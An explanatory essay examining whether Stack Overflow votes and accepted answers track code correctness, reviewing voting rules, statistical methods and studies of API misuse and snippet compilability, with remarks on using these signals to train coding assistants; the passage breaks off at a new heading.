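# Whether Stack Overflow votes and accepted answers track correctness

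## What do votes and acceptance record, and what would it mean for an answer to be correct?

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. It opened in 2008 and is part of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that run on the same software and share most of their rules. Each question has its own page, with answers from other users below it. Many answers include a snippet, a piece of code that is often not a complete program. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked the question (the asker) can mark one as accepted.

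Votes and acceptances matter beyond the site because AI companies train coding assistants on its posts. In October 2026 a senior Stack Overflow executive wrote, in a post reprinted by the technology news site Slashdot (2026), that its "human-validated content" is used to train and improve models. "Validated" is a strong word here, because on the public site the validation consists mostly of votes and acceptances, and neither requires anyone to run the code.

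### Votes and the score

Users can vote an answer up or down, and the answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The score alone doesn't show how many votes of each kind an answer received. A score of 9 may come from nine upvotes and no downvotes, or from 30 upvotes and 21 downvotes. An answer with no votes has a score of 0. The top-scored answer is the one with the highest score among the answers to a question.

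The right to vote has long depended on reputation, the points that users earn mainly when others upvote their posts. *What's new at Stack Overflow: November 2025* (Stack Overflow, 2025) gave the thresholds as 15 points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote. *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (Stack Overflow, 2010) set the effect of each vote on an answer: an upvote earned the author 10 points, while a downvote took 2 from the author and 1 from the voter. Under these rules, an answer with one upvote and five downvotes has a score of −4, but its author has lost no net reputation. A wrong answer can easily go without downvotes, because a reader who notices the error may have too few points to downvote or may not want to lose one.

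In autumn 2025 Stack Overflow opened voting to everyone. Users below the reputation thresholds now get "free votes", which the company first tried as an experiment and which are meant to teach newcomers how voting works. The announcement gives no rule for how free votes count toward the score. According to *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), reputation requirements had once been a practical defence against spam and bad actors but now kept new members from contributing. This reasoning concerns participation rather than accuracy. Any dataset that ends before autumn 2025 holds only votes from people who had passed the old thresholds.

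Voting and acceptance otherwise seem to have stayed the same. *Your sneak peek at the redesigned Stack Overflow* (Stack Overflow, 2026) lists a new look, a wider layout, simpler navigation and more kinds of question, but no new rule for votes or acceptance. The new kinds of question do affect what a score can mean. On 19 February 2026, the company extended its experiment with opinion-based questions to all users (*What's new at Stack Overflow: March 2026*, Stack Overflow, 2026). A question about which framework people prefer may have no correct answer, and a high score there records agreement.

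In Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), the company tied votes to correctness, saying that good content rises and "wrong or incorrect content is voted to the bottom". Its 2025 wording is vaguer, with votes indicating the posts "that the community values". *Why is voting important*, a help page for Stack Internal, the product the company sells to firms for internal use, reserves upvotes for posts that "show research effort and are useful and clear", which can be true of an answer that contains a bug. The page also lists spotting inaccurate content among the purposes of voting. On Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where users discuss the network's rules, a user who wrote a well-liked guide to voting called votes "largely subjective" and judged a post by whether it helps the site.

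Earlier votes also influence later ones. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, Skeet (2009) wrote that if one answer has a couple of votes and its neighbour has none, more people read the first, and it collects still more votes. He also noticed an opposite effect, in which users give a "sympathy" upvote to a mediocre answer whose score has gone negative. Skeet, one of the site's most prolific answerers, was reporting an impression, not a measurement. If he was right, part of any score reflects the order in which votes arrived.

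### Acceptance

Only the asker can accept an answer. According to the Meta Stack Exchange FAQ, the asker must wait 15 minutes after posting the question and can accept only one answer at a time, but can switch to another answer or withdraw acceptance at any time. A vote, by contrast, locks after a brief grace period unless somebody edits the post. Acceptance earns the answer's author 15 points and the asker 2. Askers can also accept their own answers after 48 hours, but they earn no points for doing so. Unlike most sites in the network, Stack Overflow does not pin the accepted answer to the top of the page.

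Stack Overflow's *Why can't I accept my own answer* (2008) calls accepting an answer "completely optional", so a question without an accepted answer may still have a good one. The asker may have fixed the problem and left without accepting an answer.

The site has described the acceptance mark inconsistently. The user post *Accepted answers* compared two official texts. The tooltip on the mark read "The question owner accepted this as the best answer", while the About page read "Accepting doesn't mean it's the best answer", only that it worked. The FAQ is closer to the About page, since it concludes that askers should accept the answer that was "most helpful to you, personally". It also asks them to make sure the answer is good for others to follow, and commenters below it have argued for years about which consideration should take priority.

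"Best" implies a comparison, and an asker who accepts the first answer that works has not made one. The FAQ suggests waiting a day or two if the answers so far are not quite satisfying, because a question with an accepted answer tends to get less attention. Accepting early can therefore discourage a better answer. For askers who find none of the answers suitable, one of the FAQ's suggestions is to accept "the best answer of the bunch". In that case, acceptance does not show that the problem was solved.

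### Five senses of "correct"

Whether these marks track correctness depends on what one takes correctness to be. At least five different things go by the name.

An answer may be correct in the sense that it *solved the asker's problem*. The asker is the authority on this and usually knows within minutes. A voter can tell only from having had the same problem, and may have had a slightly different one.

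An answer may be correct in the sense that its code *runs*, meaning that it compiles, finishes and gives the expected output on the inputs somebody tried. The asker normally sees whether it does. Voters can find out by trying the code, but the site does not ask them to, and a snippet often needs surrounding code before it will run.

An answer may be correct in the sense that it *uses the library properly*. A library is ready-made code that programmers use through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions it offers. API misuse means calling one of these functions without the checks, order of calls or error handling it needs. For example, an answer's code might open a file, read it, and close it on the last line. If the reading fails halfway, the last line never runs and the file stays open. An asker or voter who tries the code on an intact file sees nothing wrong, but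 on a server that runs for months, the unclosed files pile up until the program can't open any more.

An answer may be correct in the sense that it is *secure*. Suppose an asker's program refuses to connect to a server because it cannot verify the server's TLS certificate, the digital document by which a server proves its identity on an encrypted connection. An answer offers code that accepts every certificate. The error message disappears, the asker accepts the answer, and other people with the same error upvote it. But the connection succeeds only because the check is gone, and anyone who controls the network between the program and the server can now pose as the server. An answer is insecure if its code breaks a stated security rule in this way.

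Finally, an answer may be *right for today's versions* of the software. The line `print "hello"` prints a word in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3. An answer that newer software has overtaken is obsolete. It is "legacy" if it still works for the old version and "invalid" if it no longer works, for instance because it relies on a web service that has shut down. The asker could check only whether the code worked with the version installed at the time. Later voters can find out that it has stopped working, but the upvotes from earlier years remain in the score.

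Askers and voters can therefore tell fairly well whether an answer is correct in the first two senses, and later voters can tell whether it is correct in the last. For library use and security, neither group usually runs a test that could expose the fault. Votes may still be informative on those points, because an experienced reader may notice an unclosed file or a missing certificate check just by reading the code, and vote accordingly. Only data can show how many voters read that way, and whether their votes outweigh those of people who upvote because their error is gone.

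### Prevalence and association

Even when "correct" has one fixed meaning, prevalence and association are easy to confuse. *Prevalence* is the share of answers in a group that have some fault, and *association* is the difference in that share between two groups. In an invented example, an expert checks 1,000 questions with two answers each and finds the fault in 300 of the 1,000 top-scored answers and 500 of the 1,000 others. Prevalence is 30% among the top-scored answers and 50% among the rest, so the association is 20 percentage points.

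Votes help in this example. Someone who always copies the top-scored answer gets faulty code 30% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who picks between the two at random. But many top-scored answers are still faulty. So a 30% fault rate among top-scored answers doesn't show that votes are uninformative, and a link between higher scores and fewer faults doesn't show that a high-scored answer is safe to copy. Conversely, if 2% of the answers in both groups were faulty, copying the top-scored answer would be fairly safe, but the votes wouldn't make it any safer.

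Scores and correctness can also be associated without voters noticing faults. An answer to a question that a million people have read will collect more votes than an equally good answer to an obscure question, and an old answer has had longer to collect them. If old answers are also more often obsolete, high scores will go with obsolescence across the site, even if no voter has ever preferred an obsolete answer to a current one. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in question popularity, but one answer may still be years older than the other.

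### Comparing scores between groups

Many researchers first sort answers into faulty and clean (without the fault), then compare the scores of the two groups. Comparing mean scores is misleading on Stack Overflow because most answers get a handful of votes and a few get thousands. Suppose four clean answers have scores of 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four faulty ones have scores of 0, 1, 4 and 3,000. The means are 4.5 and 751.25, which suggests that voters strongly prefer faulty code. Changing just the one score of 3,000 to 9 lowers the faulty group's mean to 3.5, below that of the clean group.

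The Mann-Whitney test avoids this by using only the order of the scores. It checks whether values in one group tend to rank higher than values in the other. The researcher pairs each clean answer with each faulty one (4 × 4 = 16 pairs) and counts the pairs in which the clean answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here the count, known as *U*, is 10. If scores had nothing to do with faults, *U* would average half of the pairs, or 8. There are 70 ways to divide eight different scores into two groups of four, and 48 of them give a *U* at least as far from 8 as this one. The *p*-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large by chance alone, is therefore 48/70, or about 0.69, so these eight answers are no evidence that scores are related to faults.

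Cliff's delta measures how large the tendency is:

δ = (pairings in which the clean answer scores higher − pairings in which the faulty one does) ÷ all pairings

In the example, δ = (10 − 6) ÷ 16 = 0.25. It ranges from −1, where every faulty answer outscores every clean one, through 0, where neither group tends to rank higher, to +1. Changing the 3,000 to 9 alters neither *U* nor δ, because both are higher than every score in the clean group.

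Researchers need both statistics because Stack Overflow has millions of answers, and in large samples even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 10,000 answers in each group and few ties, a delta of 0.02 gives a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But at that delta the clean answer ranks higher than the faulty one in only about 51 of every 100 pairings, which is too small a difference to help anyone choose between two answers. Papers in software engineering commonly call a delta below 0.147 in absolute value negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything beyond that large. These cut-offs are conventions, but they keep readers from mistaking a tiny *p*-value for a strong effect.

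People who train coding assistants use votes and acceptance differently, as labels on individual answers. They train a model on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same question with one labelled better, so that the model learns to prefer answers like the one labelled better. *Label noise* is the share of training labels that are wrong about the property the trainer cares about. In the certificate example, a label favouring the accepted answer is right if the trainer wants code that clears the asker's error message, but wrong if the trainer wants code that is safe to deploy.

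## How often do askers and voters prefer different answers, and why?

Askers and voters usually prefer the same answer. *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack Overflow* (Ellmann and Schnecke, 2018) used the site's data as of May 2014 to examine accepted answers to questions with at least one other answer. In 18.45% of cases (58,293 answers), the accepted answer did not have the highest score. An asker choosing at random between two answers would miss the higher-scored one about half the time, so 18% indicates considerable agreement.

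Counting only accepted answers that had a rival raises this figure considerably. A lone answer is always the top-scored answer to its question, so including lone answers would lower the rate by adding cases in which the asker and voters could not have disagreed. The percentage implies that about 316,000 accepted answers had a rival. Elsewhere in the paper, Ellmann and Schnecke use a sample of a million questions, of which about 582,000 have an accepted answer. If the 58,293 come from that sample, which the numbers suggest but the paper does not state, the rate across all accepted answers would be only about 10%.

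The decimals in the 18.45% figure are hard to trust. The paper later gives the same percentage for very different counts, 182,333 of 988,255 posts, without explaining the match. It is also unclear how ties were counted, and they must be common because most answers get only a few votes. It is fair to read the result as somewhat under one in five.

One example is question 309424, in which a programmer asks how to turn an InputStream (Java's name for a source of incoming bytes) into a String. The asker accepted one answer, but voters gave another a higher score. Java offers several ways to do this, so the asker and voters could disagree without either being wrong.

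In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers with IT jobs to pick the better of two answers from the text alone, without seeing the accepted mark, scores, names or reputation. On the 184 questions that passed quality checks, the workers' combined choice matched the asker's 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The workers often disagreed among themselves too, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the mismatch with askers is therefore probably due to taste, or to guesswork by workers who did not have the problem themselves.

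The 34% mismatch is not directly comparable with the 18%, because these answers were short and every question had both a male and a female answerer. Still, readers who could not see the accepted mark agreed with askers less often than voters did, as one would expect if the mark itself attracts votes.

### Votes that follow acceptance

In *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow*, Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues (2015) studied every post from the site's launch in September 2008 to September 2014 to find out whether the popular vote influences the asker or the asker influences the vote. According to Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, the study found that once an asker had accepted an answer, the community voted for it instead of a rival whose score had been similar or higher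 until then. The rival's earlier score matters because an accepted answer that was already ahead might simply have been the stronger one all along.

The 18% probably understates how often voters would disagree with the asker on their own, because the acceptance mark can attract votes. In an invented example, answer A has 2 points and answer B has 3 when the asker accepts A. Of the next 20 people to upvote, 13 choose A and 7 choose B, partly because A now carries the mark. The final scores are 15 and 10, so a researcher who looks only at final scores records agreement between asker and voters, even though those who voted before the mark appeared preferred B. Nobody can tell from final scores how large the understatement is.

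The most detailed study of the mechanism covers 250 communities on the Stack Exchange network, of which Stack Overflow is one. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed 23 million votes cast up to September 2014. The journal version of *The myopia of crowds*, which they published a year later, counts almost 35 million. They kept only questions with an accepted answer and at least two answers in total. For each vote or acceptance, they recorded what the answers looked like just beforehand, including their order on the page, score, length and age, and the author's reputation. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the probability that a user chooses an answer as

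P(chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

where the x's are the answer's attributes and each coefficient β shows how strongly an attribute goes with being chosen. The regression was "penalised", meaning that the fit maximises

log-likelihood − λ(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model matches the choices users made. The second term penalizes large coefficients, so an attribute that adds little gets a coefficient near zero, and the model is less likely to fit noise. Most attributes were entered as percentiles so that the sizes of their coefficients can be compared. The study used separate models for votes before acceptance, votes after acceptance and acceptances themselves, and for each number of answers from 2 to 20.

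An answer's position on the page and its word share (its share of all the words in the answers to that question) mattered most. Reputation, links and readability mattered little. Burghardt and colleagues interpret position and word share as mental shortcuts because users relied on them more as the number of answers grew, as people would if they had stopped reading every answer. The results held when the researchers excluded the largest community of each type.

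Votes also depended on whether an answer had been accepted. Voters already tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept. After acceptance they usually favoured it more, and the effect grew with the number of answers. Accepting an answer does not normally improve its text, so Burghardt and colleagues conclude that voters use the asker's choice as a cue.

It is plausible that voters trust the asker's choice, but some of the apparent trust may be the usual advantage of appearing at the top of the page. In those years Stack Overflow always showed the accepted answer first, as Ellmann and Schnecke note, whereas Burghardt and his co-authors describe the page order as depending on score alone. The site no longer pins accepted answers, so newer votes should not reflect this advantage.

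Late voters may also differ from early ones. Someone who arrives from a search engine a year later, with the same error message, may try the accepted answer first because of its checkmark and upvote it when it works. That vote is evidence that the answer works, but not that it is better than the other answer, which the voter never tried.

### Are votes the better standard?

Researchers have often treated the accepted answer as the best one. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that the most upvoted answer may be a better standard, because askers seem to rely on shortcuts more than voters do. Their evidence is that askers' choices are easier to predict. They trained models on choices made through the end of 2013 and tested them on choices from 2014. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn unchosen one, which is 0.5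 for guessing. When there were many answers on the page, the models reached about 0.9, and a model given only the order of the answers did almost as well. Acceptances were more predictable than votes cast before acceptance, and usually more predictable than later votes.

One proposed explanation is that askers may want anything that solves their problem, while voters look for general and informative answers. Another is that askers may have been less able to recognise a good answer, because voting required 15 reputation points at the time and asking required none.

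However, the predictability of askers' choices is only weak evidence that those choices are unreliable. If competent early voters have already pushed the best answer to the top, an asker who accepts it is both predictable and right. Burghardt and colleagues concede that their data cannot fully separate shortcuts from answer quality, and they call for a laboratory study that holds quality constant. They tested only how people choose answers. Their suggestion that those choices are unreliable remains a hypothesis, because they never checked whether any answer was correct.

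Even if one accepts the premise, it applies best to votes cast before acceptance. The displayed score, which is also the score in most datasets, adds later votes to these. On the technical sites, later votes were significantly more predictable than earlier ones, and Burghardt and colleagues surmise that users default to the accepted answer. To measure voters' opinion separately from the asker's, a study should count only the votes cast before acceptance, as their analysis did, though many answers will then have hardly any votes.

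Burghardt and colleagues report a "surprisingly low" correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance, which can be consistent with the 82% agreement that Ellmann and Schnecke's data imply. Suppose that on an obscure question the accepted answer has a score of 3 and its rival has 1, while on a popular question the accepted answer has 200 and its rival 150. The accepted answer scores higher both times, but the correlation between score and acceptance across the four answers is only about 0.15, because scores differ much more between the questions than within each one. Burghardt and colleagues do not specify in their preprint whether they calculated the correlation within questions or across them. If they calculated it across questions, the low figure mostly shows that a raw score means little without knowing how many people saw the question.

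Figl and colleagues ran something close to the experiment that Burghardt's group asked for. They built an imitation of Stack Overflow with three Python questions, each with three answers whose code worked and gave similar results. The 91 participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7. One group saw scores of 10, 3 and 0 beside the answers, from top to bottom, and the other saw no scores. Neither position nor the presence of scores significantly affected the ratings, but comments in the code did. A block of explanatory comments raised the rating by about 1.5 points over uncommented code, and end-of-line comments raised it by about 0.6.

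The experiment made scores easy to ignore, so its result is only weak evidence against the idea that they sway people. As Figl's team point out, participants could read everything because there were only three answers, and the shortcuts Burghardt found were strongest on pages with many answers. The top score was also only 10, and the page had no accepted mark. Participants had been told to read the answers in full before rating them, whereas a programmer in a hurry may never scroll to the third. When Figl and colleagues asked participants with Stack Overflow experience what matters to them on the real site, the accepted mark averaged 67 out of 100 and the answerer's reputation 21. The experiment does suggest that careful readers reward good explanation, but it cannot show whether they notice errors, because the answers contained none.

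### What predicts acceptance

An answer's length relative to its rivals is one of the better predictors of whether it is chosen. Amendola and colleagues found that the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time in a set of 24,496 questions posted since 2017. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, compared with 754 for the others. Questions had a little over two answers each, so a random pick would be the longest slightly less than half the time. The set excludes answers posted after the accepted one, so the accepted answer's author could always improve on the others, but the pattern was similar in a second set that included answers from the following day. Length in itself seems not to help. In Burghardt's models, answers with a larger share of the total words in a question's answers were more likely to be chosen, but the absolute number of words had a slightly negative coefficient.

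Ellmann and Schnecke found that voters want somewhat more text than askers do. An answer's chance of acceptance rose above average from about 50 words, but its score did so only from about 75. Longer answers may be more complete, or just easier to notice. Askers were also content with answers that were up to 90% code, while voters favoured answers with no more than 60%. Ellmann and Schnecke suspect that voters value extra information for future use, while askers need enough to get on with their work. When the question contained code, the accepted answer did too in 82% of cases, compared with 47% when it did not.

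In *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers*, Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell (2019) examined 249,588 answers to questions from 2014 to 2016. Every question had at least two answers, one of them accepted. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and a neural network to tell accepted answers from the rest. Both models relied most on the length of the code, the time between question and answer, the answerer's reputation and the similarity of wording between question and answer. The random forest's reported accuracy was 71.7%. Because 64.5% of the answers were not accepted, labelling every answer "not accepted" would have been almost as accurate. These features therefore miss much of what decides acceptance. One obvious candidate is whether the code solved the asker's problem.

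The studies differ on how much an answerer's reputation matters. In Amendola and colleagues' data, the accepted answer came from the user with the higher reputation 56% of the time. Reputation was also one of the strongest predictors of acceptance in Omondiagbe and colleagues' study of Java and JavaScript answers. It hardly mattered in Burghardt's models, probably because they also included the answer's position on the page, which the Java and JavaScript study did not, and experienced users' answers may tend to end up near the top. Reputation is a crude guide to expertise anyway. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise* studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points and found that 13.8% had earned most of their points by asking questions.

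People usually mention speed first, and the evidence on it is mixed. Matthews (2014), in *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, found that timing predicts acceptance as strongly as structural features of the answer do. Ellmann and Schnecke guess that some askers accept the first answer they get. But Omondiagbe and colleagues report that accepted answers tended to take longer to arrive. Their evidence for that direction is weak because they infer it from positive weights, and a random forest's usual importance weights are never negative. In Burghardt's models, the order in which answers arrived had little effect, and askers in the preprint leaned slightly towards newer answers.

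To be accepted, an answer probably has to arrive while the asker is still paying attention, but voters can reward it later. Matthews found a small group of questions on which new answers won approval long after the first exchange and sometimes overtook the early ones. On these questions, askers and voters disagree because they chose from different sets of answers. The asker could move the accepted mark to the newer answer but has little reason to come back, which becomes a bigger problem when the accepted answer goes out of date.

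### Questions without an accepted answer

Everything so far concerns questions with an accepted answer. Yazdaninia, Lo and Sami (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 47% of the site's more than 18 million questions had no accepted answer by August 2019, compared with about 24% in 2009. Of the 8.6 million questions without an accepted answer in 2019, 6.6 million had received at least one answer. More than a third of all questions therefore had answers but none accepted.

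Some of those answers were useless. Yazdaninia and colleagues describe a user who asked for JavaScript and got PHP. In another of their examples, the asker wanted to add comments to a WordPress post that visitors would not see, and some replies offered visible ones. That question had well-received answers, so the voters and the asker were apparently judging different things. In other cases, the asker may have solved the problem and closed the page. Ellmann and Schnecke found that 30.8% of the questions in their sample had answers but no accepted one, and they suggest that the answers were unsuitable. But they also observe that very active members often don't accept an answer even when the community has rated one highly, which fits poorly with that explanation.

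The acceptance rate also depends on when it is measured. Calefato and colleagues found accepted answers on 35% of the questions from one month of 2014. When Yazdaninia's team later re-counted the questions from that month, they found 59%. Askers had accepted a few thousand more answers in the meantime, but the rate rose mainly because about 30,000 of the 87,000 questions had disappeared from the site.

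An answer that wasn't accepted was not necessarily judged worse. The asker may have preferred another answer, the answer may have arrived too late, or the asker may never have accepted anything. Each question can have only one accepted answer, so if four answers are correct, at least three of them are not accepted. Of the 249,588 answers in the Java and JavaScript study, 160,981 were not accepted, and nobody knows how many of those would have worked. Restricting a dataset to questions with an accepted answer removes the askers who never chose, but it doesn't solve the problems of late answers and the limit of one accepted answer per question.

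### One trial and many readers

Askers know things that voters don't, including what they were trying to do and details they left out of the question, such as a library they could not install. They have usually also run the code, so acceptance is decent evidence that the answer worked once, in one setting. However, askers do accept insecure answers.

A hundred voters who try an answer in different projects would find failures that one asker could not, and experienced voters can compare the answer with better methods they know. Voters also keep arriving after the asker has left, so they can reward answers posted after the asker chose one. But people can upvote an answer without trying it. A vote from someone who saw the code work in another project adds one point to the score, the same as a vote from someone who found the explanation clear and never ran the code.

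## Do highly voted and accepted answers contain fewer programming errors?

Accepted and upvoted answers contained slightly fewer errors than others in the largest check of this kind. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) examined 217,818 Java answers for API misuse and found potential violations in about 31%. The rate was apparently 29% among accepted or upvoted answers and 34% among the rest. The team nevertheless concluded that accepted and upvoted posts are "not necessarily more reliable" than others. Whether that conclusion is fair depends partly on what the team counted as misuse.

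### Rules inferred from GitHub

No complete set of rules exists for using Java's many library methods, so the team inferred rules from code on GitHub, where programmers store and share projects. If most established projects close a file after writing to it, an answer that leaves the file open looks suspect. Zhang's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance*, describes the procedure in detail. The procedure covers 100 Java methods, 70 of them common on Stack Overflow and 30 from a benchmark of known misuses. The tool, ExampleCheck, inferred the rules from 380,125 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 revisions and two contributors.

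One of the methods is `FileChannel.write`, which writes data to a file. ExampleCheck found 2,230 pieces of code that call it. It removed the lines not directly related to the call, reduced the rest to a sequence of calls and control structures, and searched for recurring sequences. In 1,829 pieces (82%), the call was inside a try-catch block, which lets a program respond to an error instead of crashing. In 1,267 (57%), a call to `close` followed.

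ExampleCheck also collects the conditions that projects check before calling a method, and uses a theorem prover to merge equivalent ones. For whole numbers, `i >= 0` and `-1 < i` count as one condition. The tool first keeps only patterns that more than half of the code follows, and lowers that threshold in steps if it finds none.

This produced 245 patterns. The team compared them with online documentation and kept 180, which cover 85 of the 100 methods. The other 15 are simple, such as `System.nanoTime`, which reads the system clock and needs no special care. Answers that use only those 15 are included in the total of 217,818, although the tool can never flag them.

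ExampleCheck then compared the patterns with Java answers from Stack Overflow's October 2016 data. An answer passes if its code contains the pattern's calls in the right order and under conditions at least as strict as the pattern's. If several patterns do the same job, the code needs to match only one. Other researchers have since used the format to check code written by language models, as in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (2023).

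### Three kinds of misuse

Zhang sorts the violations into three kinds by what a programmer would have to change. This invented method contains all three. It takes a table of people's ages stored as text, converts the first age to a number, puts it in a buffer (a small block of memory) and reads it back.

```java
int copyFirstAge(TreeMap<String, String> ages) {
    String name = ages.firstKey();
    int age = Integer.parseInt(ages.get(name));
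    ByteBuffer buffer = ByteBuffer.allocate(4);
    buffer.putInt(age);
    return buffer.getInt();
}
```

The call to `firstKey` has an *incorrect guard condition* because it fails if the table is empty, and the code never checks for that. The call to `parseInt` has a *missing control construct* because no try-catch block handles input such as "forty", which makes the conversion fail. The last line has a *missing call*. After writing, the buffer's position is at its end, so the program must call `flip` to return to the start before reading.

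Only the missing `flip` shows up on the first run, because it makes the method fail every time. The other two faults appear only when the table is empty or an age is not a number, so an asker who tries the code on ordinary data would have no reason not to accept the answer.

Zhang counts 12,791 answers with incorrect guard conditions, 7,956 with a missing or misplaced call and 17,432 that don't properly handle exceptions (Java's term for errors that interrupt a program). Exception handling is only one of the control constructs an answer can lack. In total the tool flagged 66,897 answers, of which 76% could crash a program, 18% could leave an action unfinished and 2% could leak resources, for example by not closing a file.

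Some of these potential violations are false alarms. Two members of the team read 400 randomly chosen flagged posts, including the explanations and comments, and confirmed a real misuse in 289 (72%). If that rate holds for all flagged answers, about 22% of the 217,818 answers contain a real misuse that the tool flagged. The estimate excludes misuses the tool missed, because the team members read only flagged posts.

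Zhang's breakdown of the false alarms doesn't add up (64 in total, but 56 from one cause and 36 from another), though the causes make sense. The tool compares sequences without working out what values a variable can take, so it flags a missing check even when the value can't be out of range. It also flags correct code that few people write. For example, most projects create a date formatter in one way, which has 18,977 examples on GitHub. The tool flagged an answer that used another valid way, which has only 360 examples.

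### A gap of five points

The 29% and 34% figures are second-hand, from Pereira's 2018 lecture slides about the paper, which share its title, *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* In the dissertation's introduction to the study, Zhang cites only a weaker result about vote scores. The figures do fit the other numbers, however. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an anonymous and apparently earlier draft of the same research, classes 67% of its answers as "recognized", meaning accepted or with more upvotes than downvotes. If the same share applies here, rates of 29% and 34% average out at 30.7%, which matches 66,897 out of 217,818.

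If the split is right, chance can't explain it, because with this many answers a random gap would be a fraction of a percentage point. Recognised answers are about 15% less likely to have a flag (29 ÷ 34 = 0.85), but this gives little help in choosing between two answers. Among random pairs of one recognised and one unrecognised answer, both or neither have a flag in 57%, only the unrecognised answer has one in 24%, and only the recognised answer has one in 19%.

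"Not necessarily more reliable" is true of any single answer, since the tool flagged more than a quarter of the recognised ones. But it is misleading as a comparison of the two groups, because one group did better. The wording may be left over from the draft, whose abstract has an almost identical sentence. It was a fair summary there, since the tool flagged 51% of recognised answers and 50% of the others.

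The draft covered 31,801 answers and only the 30 benchmark methods. One rule, which required programmers to specify a locale (a language and region) when creating a date formatter, flagged 7,149 answers, or 44% of all flagged answers. Leaving out the locale is harmless in many programs, so it would be odd for voters to penalize it. The association between recognition and misuse evidently depends on which rules are counted.

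Zhang also calculated the percentage of flagged answers at each score, fitted a straight line through the percentages from score 0 to 100, and saw no strong trend in either direction. This is consistent with the five-point gap, because the "unrecognized" group consists of answers that nobody accepted and that had no net upvotes. The gap may lie between answers that somebody liked and answers that nobody did, and further upvotes may add little.

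The line is also a crude measure. Few answers have a score of 80, so the percentage at that score can vary widely by chance. Unless the fit accounts for this, that percentage affects the line as much as the percentage at score 1, which is based on many more answers.

### When unusual code is not wrong

ExampleCheck measures departure from common practice, and common practice is sometimes bad. A program that writes to a file with `PrintWriter` should close it in a "finally" block, which runs even if an error occurs. Only 17% of the GitHub code that closes a `PrintWriter` does this. The draft found that 83% of Stack Overflow examples of this method and one similar method lacked the block, so on this point the answers were no worse than the GitHub projects used to judge them.

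Some of the omissions would also be hard to copy by accident. Java code won't compile until it deals with certain exceptions, including those that `FileChannel.write` can throw, so someone who pastes an answer without the handling has to add it. The compiler doesn't require handling for `NumberFormatException`, which `parseInt` throws when the text isn't a number, so that omission can remain in a finished program.

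The hardest cases are examples that were never meant for real use. One answer in Zhang's collection creates an empty table and calls `firstKey` on it in the next line, which fails every time. The asker accepted it anyway, and six other people upvoted it. Zhang finds this surprising, but it is less so if the asker wanted to know how to call the method, because anyone who uses the answer will put data in the table first. A comment in the code about which type to declare suggests that the example was meant to show how to make the call.

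Zhang concedes that answers often use made-up data for illustration and that Stack Overflow is meant to provide a starting point, but replies that other people read the answers too. One flagged example extracts part of a fixed piece of text and works. If a beginner replaces that text with the contents of a web page, the program may crash if the page lacks the expected element. That is a good reason to put a warning beside the code, as the team's browser extension does, but a weaker reason to call the answer wrong. I would not expect voters to treat it as wrong.

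Voters may even prefer code without checks. Zhang cites earlier work in which concise code and step-by-step explanation were two key features of highly voted answers, and every try-catch block makes an example longer. Some answers put the warning in the text instead. ExampleCheck flagged one post whose text warned that the code might throw several exceptions, because the tool analyzes only the code. A careful reader of that post would know what to add.

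### Most accepted code does not run by itself

A program that won't start seems like a clearer failure than a departure from common usage. In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) tested about three million snippets from accepted answers in the site's April 2014 data. They first checked whether each snippet parses, meaning its grammar is valid. They then tried to compile the C# and Java snippets (translate them into an executable form) and ran the JavaScript and Python ones.

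| Language | Snippets | Parse | Compile or run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 810,829 | 16.00% | 0.12% |
| Java | 914,974 | 3.89% | 1.00% |
| JavaScript | 816,227 | 65.88% | 20.00% |
| Python | 527,774 | 76.22% | 25.61% |

These low rates mostly reflect how people write answers. If they measured correctness, 99% of accepted Java snippets would be broken, yet the askers evidently found them useful.

Yang and colleagues counted any text formatted as code as a snippet, including the variable names that people often format this way in the middle of a sentence. Without such single words, the share of Java snippets that parse rises from 3.89% to 6.22%. Java also expects code to sit inside a class, a named container that answers usually leave out. When the researchers automatically added the missing classes and semicolons, 19.24% parsed and 3.02% compiled.

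The remaining failures often result from missing context. An answer to a question about a variable called `keySet` doesn't need to define it, since the asker already has. Run alone, the snippet fails because `keySet` is not defined. In Python, undefined names were the most common error. Programmers expect to adapt the code they find. *How Do Developers Utilize Source Code From Stack Overflow* (2018) found that in 44% of the project files it studied, developers had to modify the code before they could use it.

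Code that runs doesn't necessarily answer the question. Of 50 runnable Python snippets that Yang and colleagues picked at random, only 16% did. Nearly two thirds were single words, which Python can run without an error even though they do nothing useful.

The study also can't show whether accepted answers contain fewer errors than others, because it includes only accepted answers. Yang and colleagues chose accepted answers because they considered the asker the best judge of whether the problem is solved. They left a comparison with top-scored answers for later work.

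### The byte-count snippet

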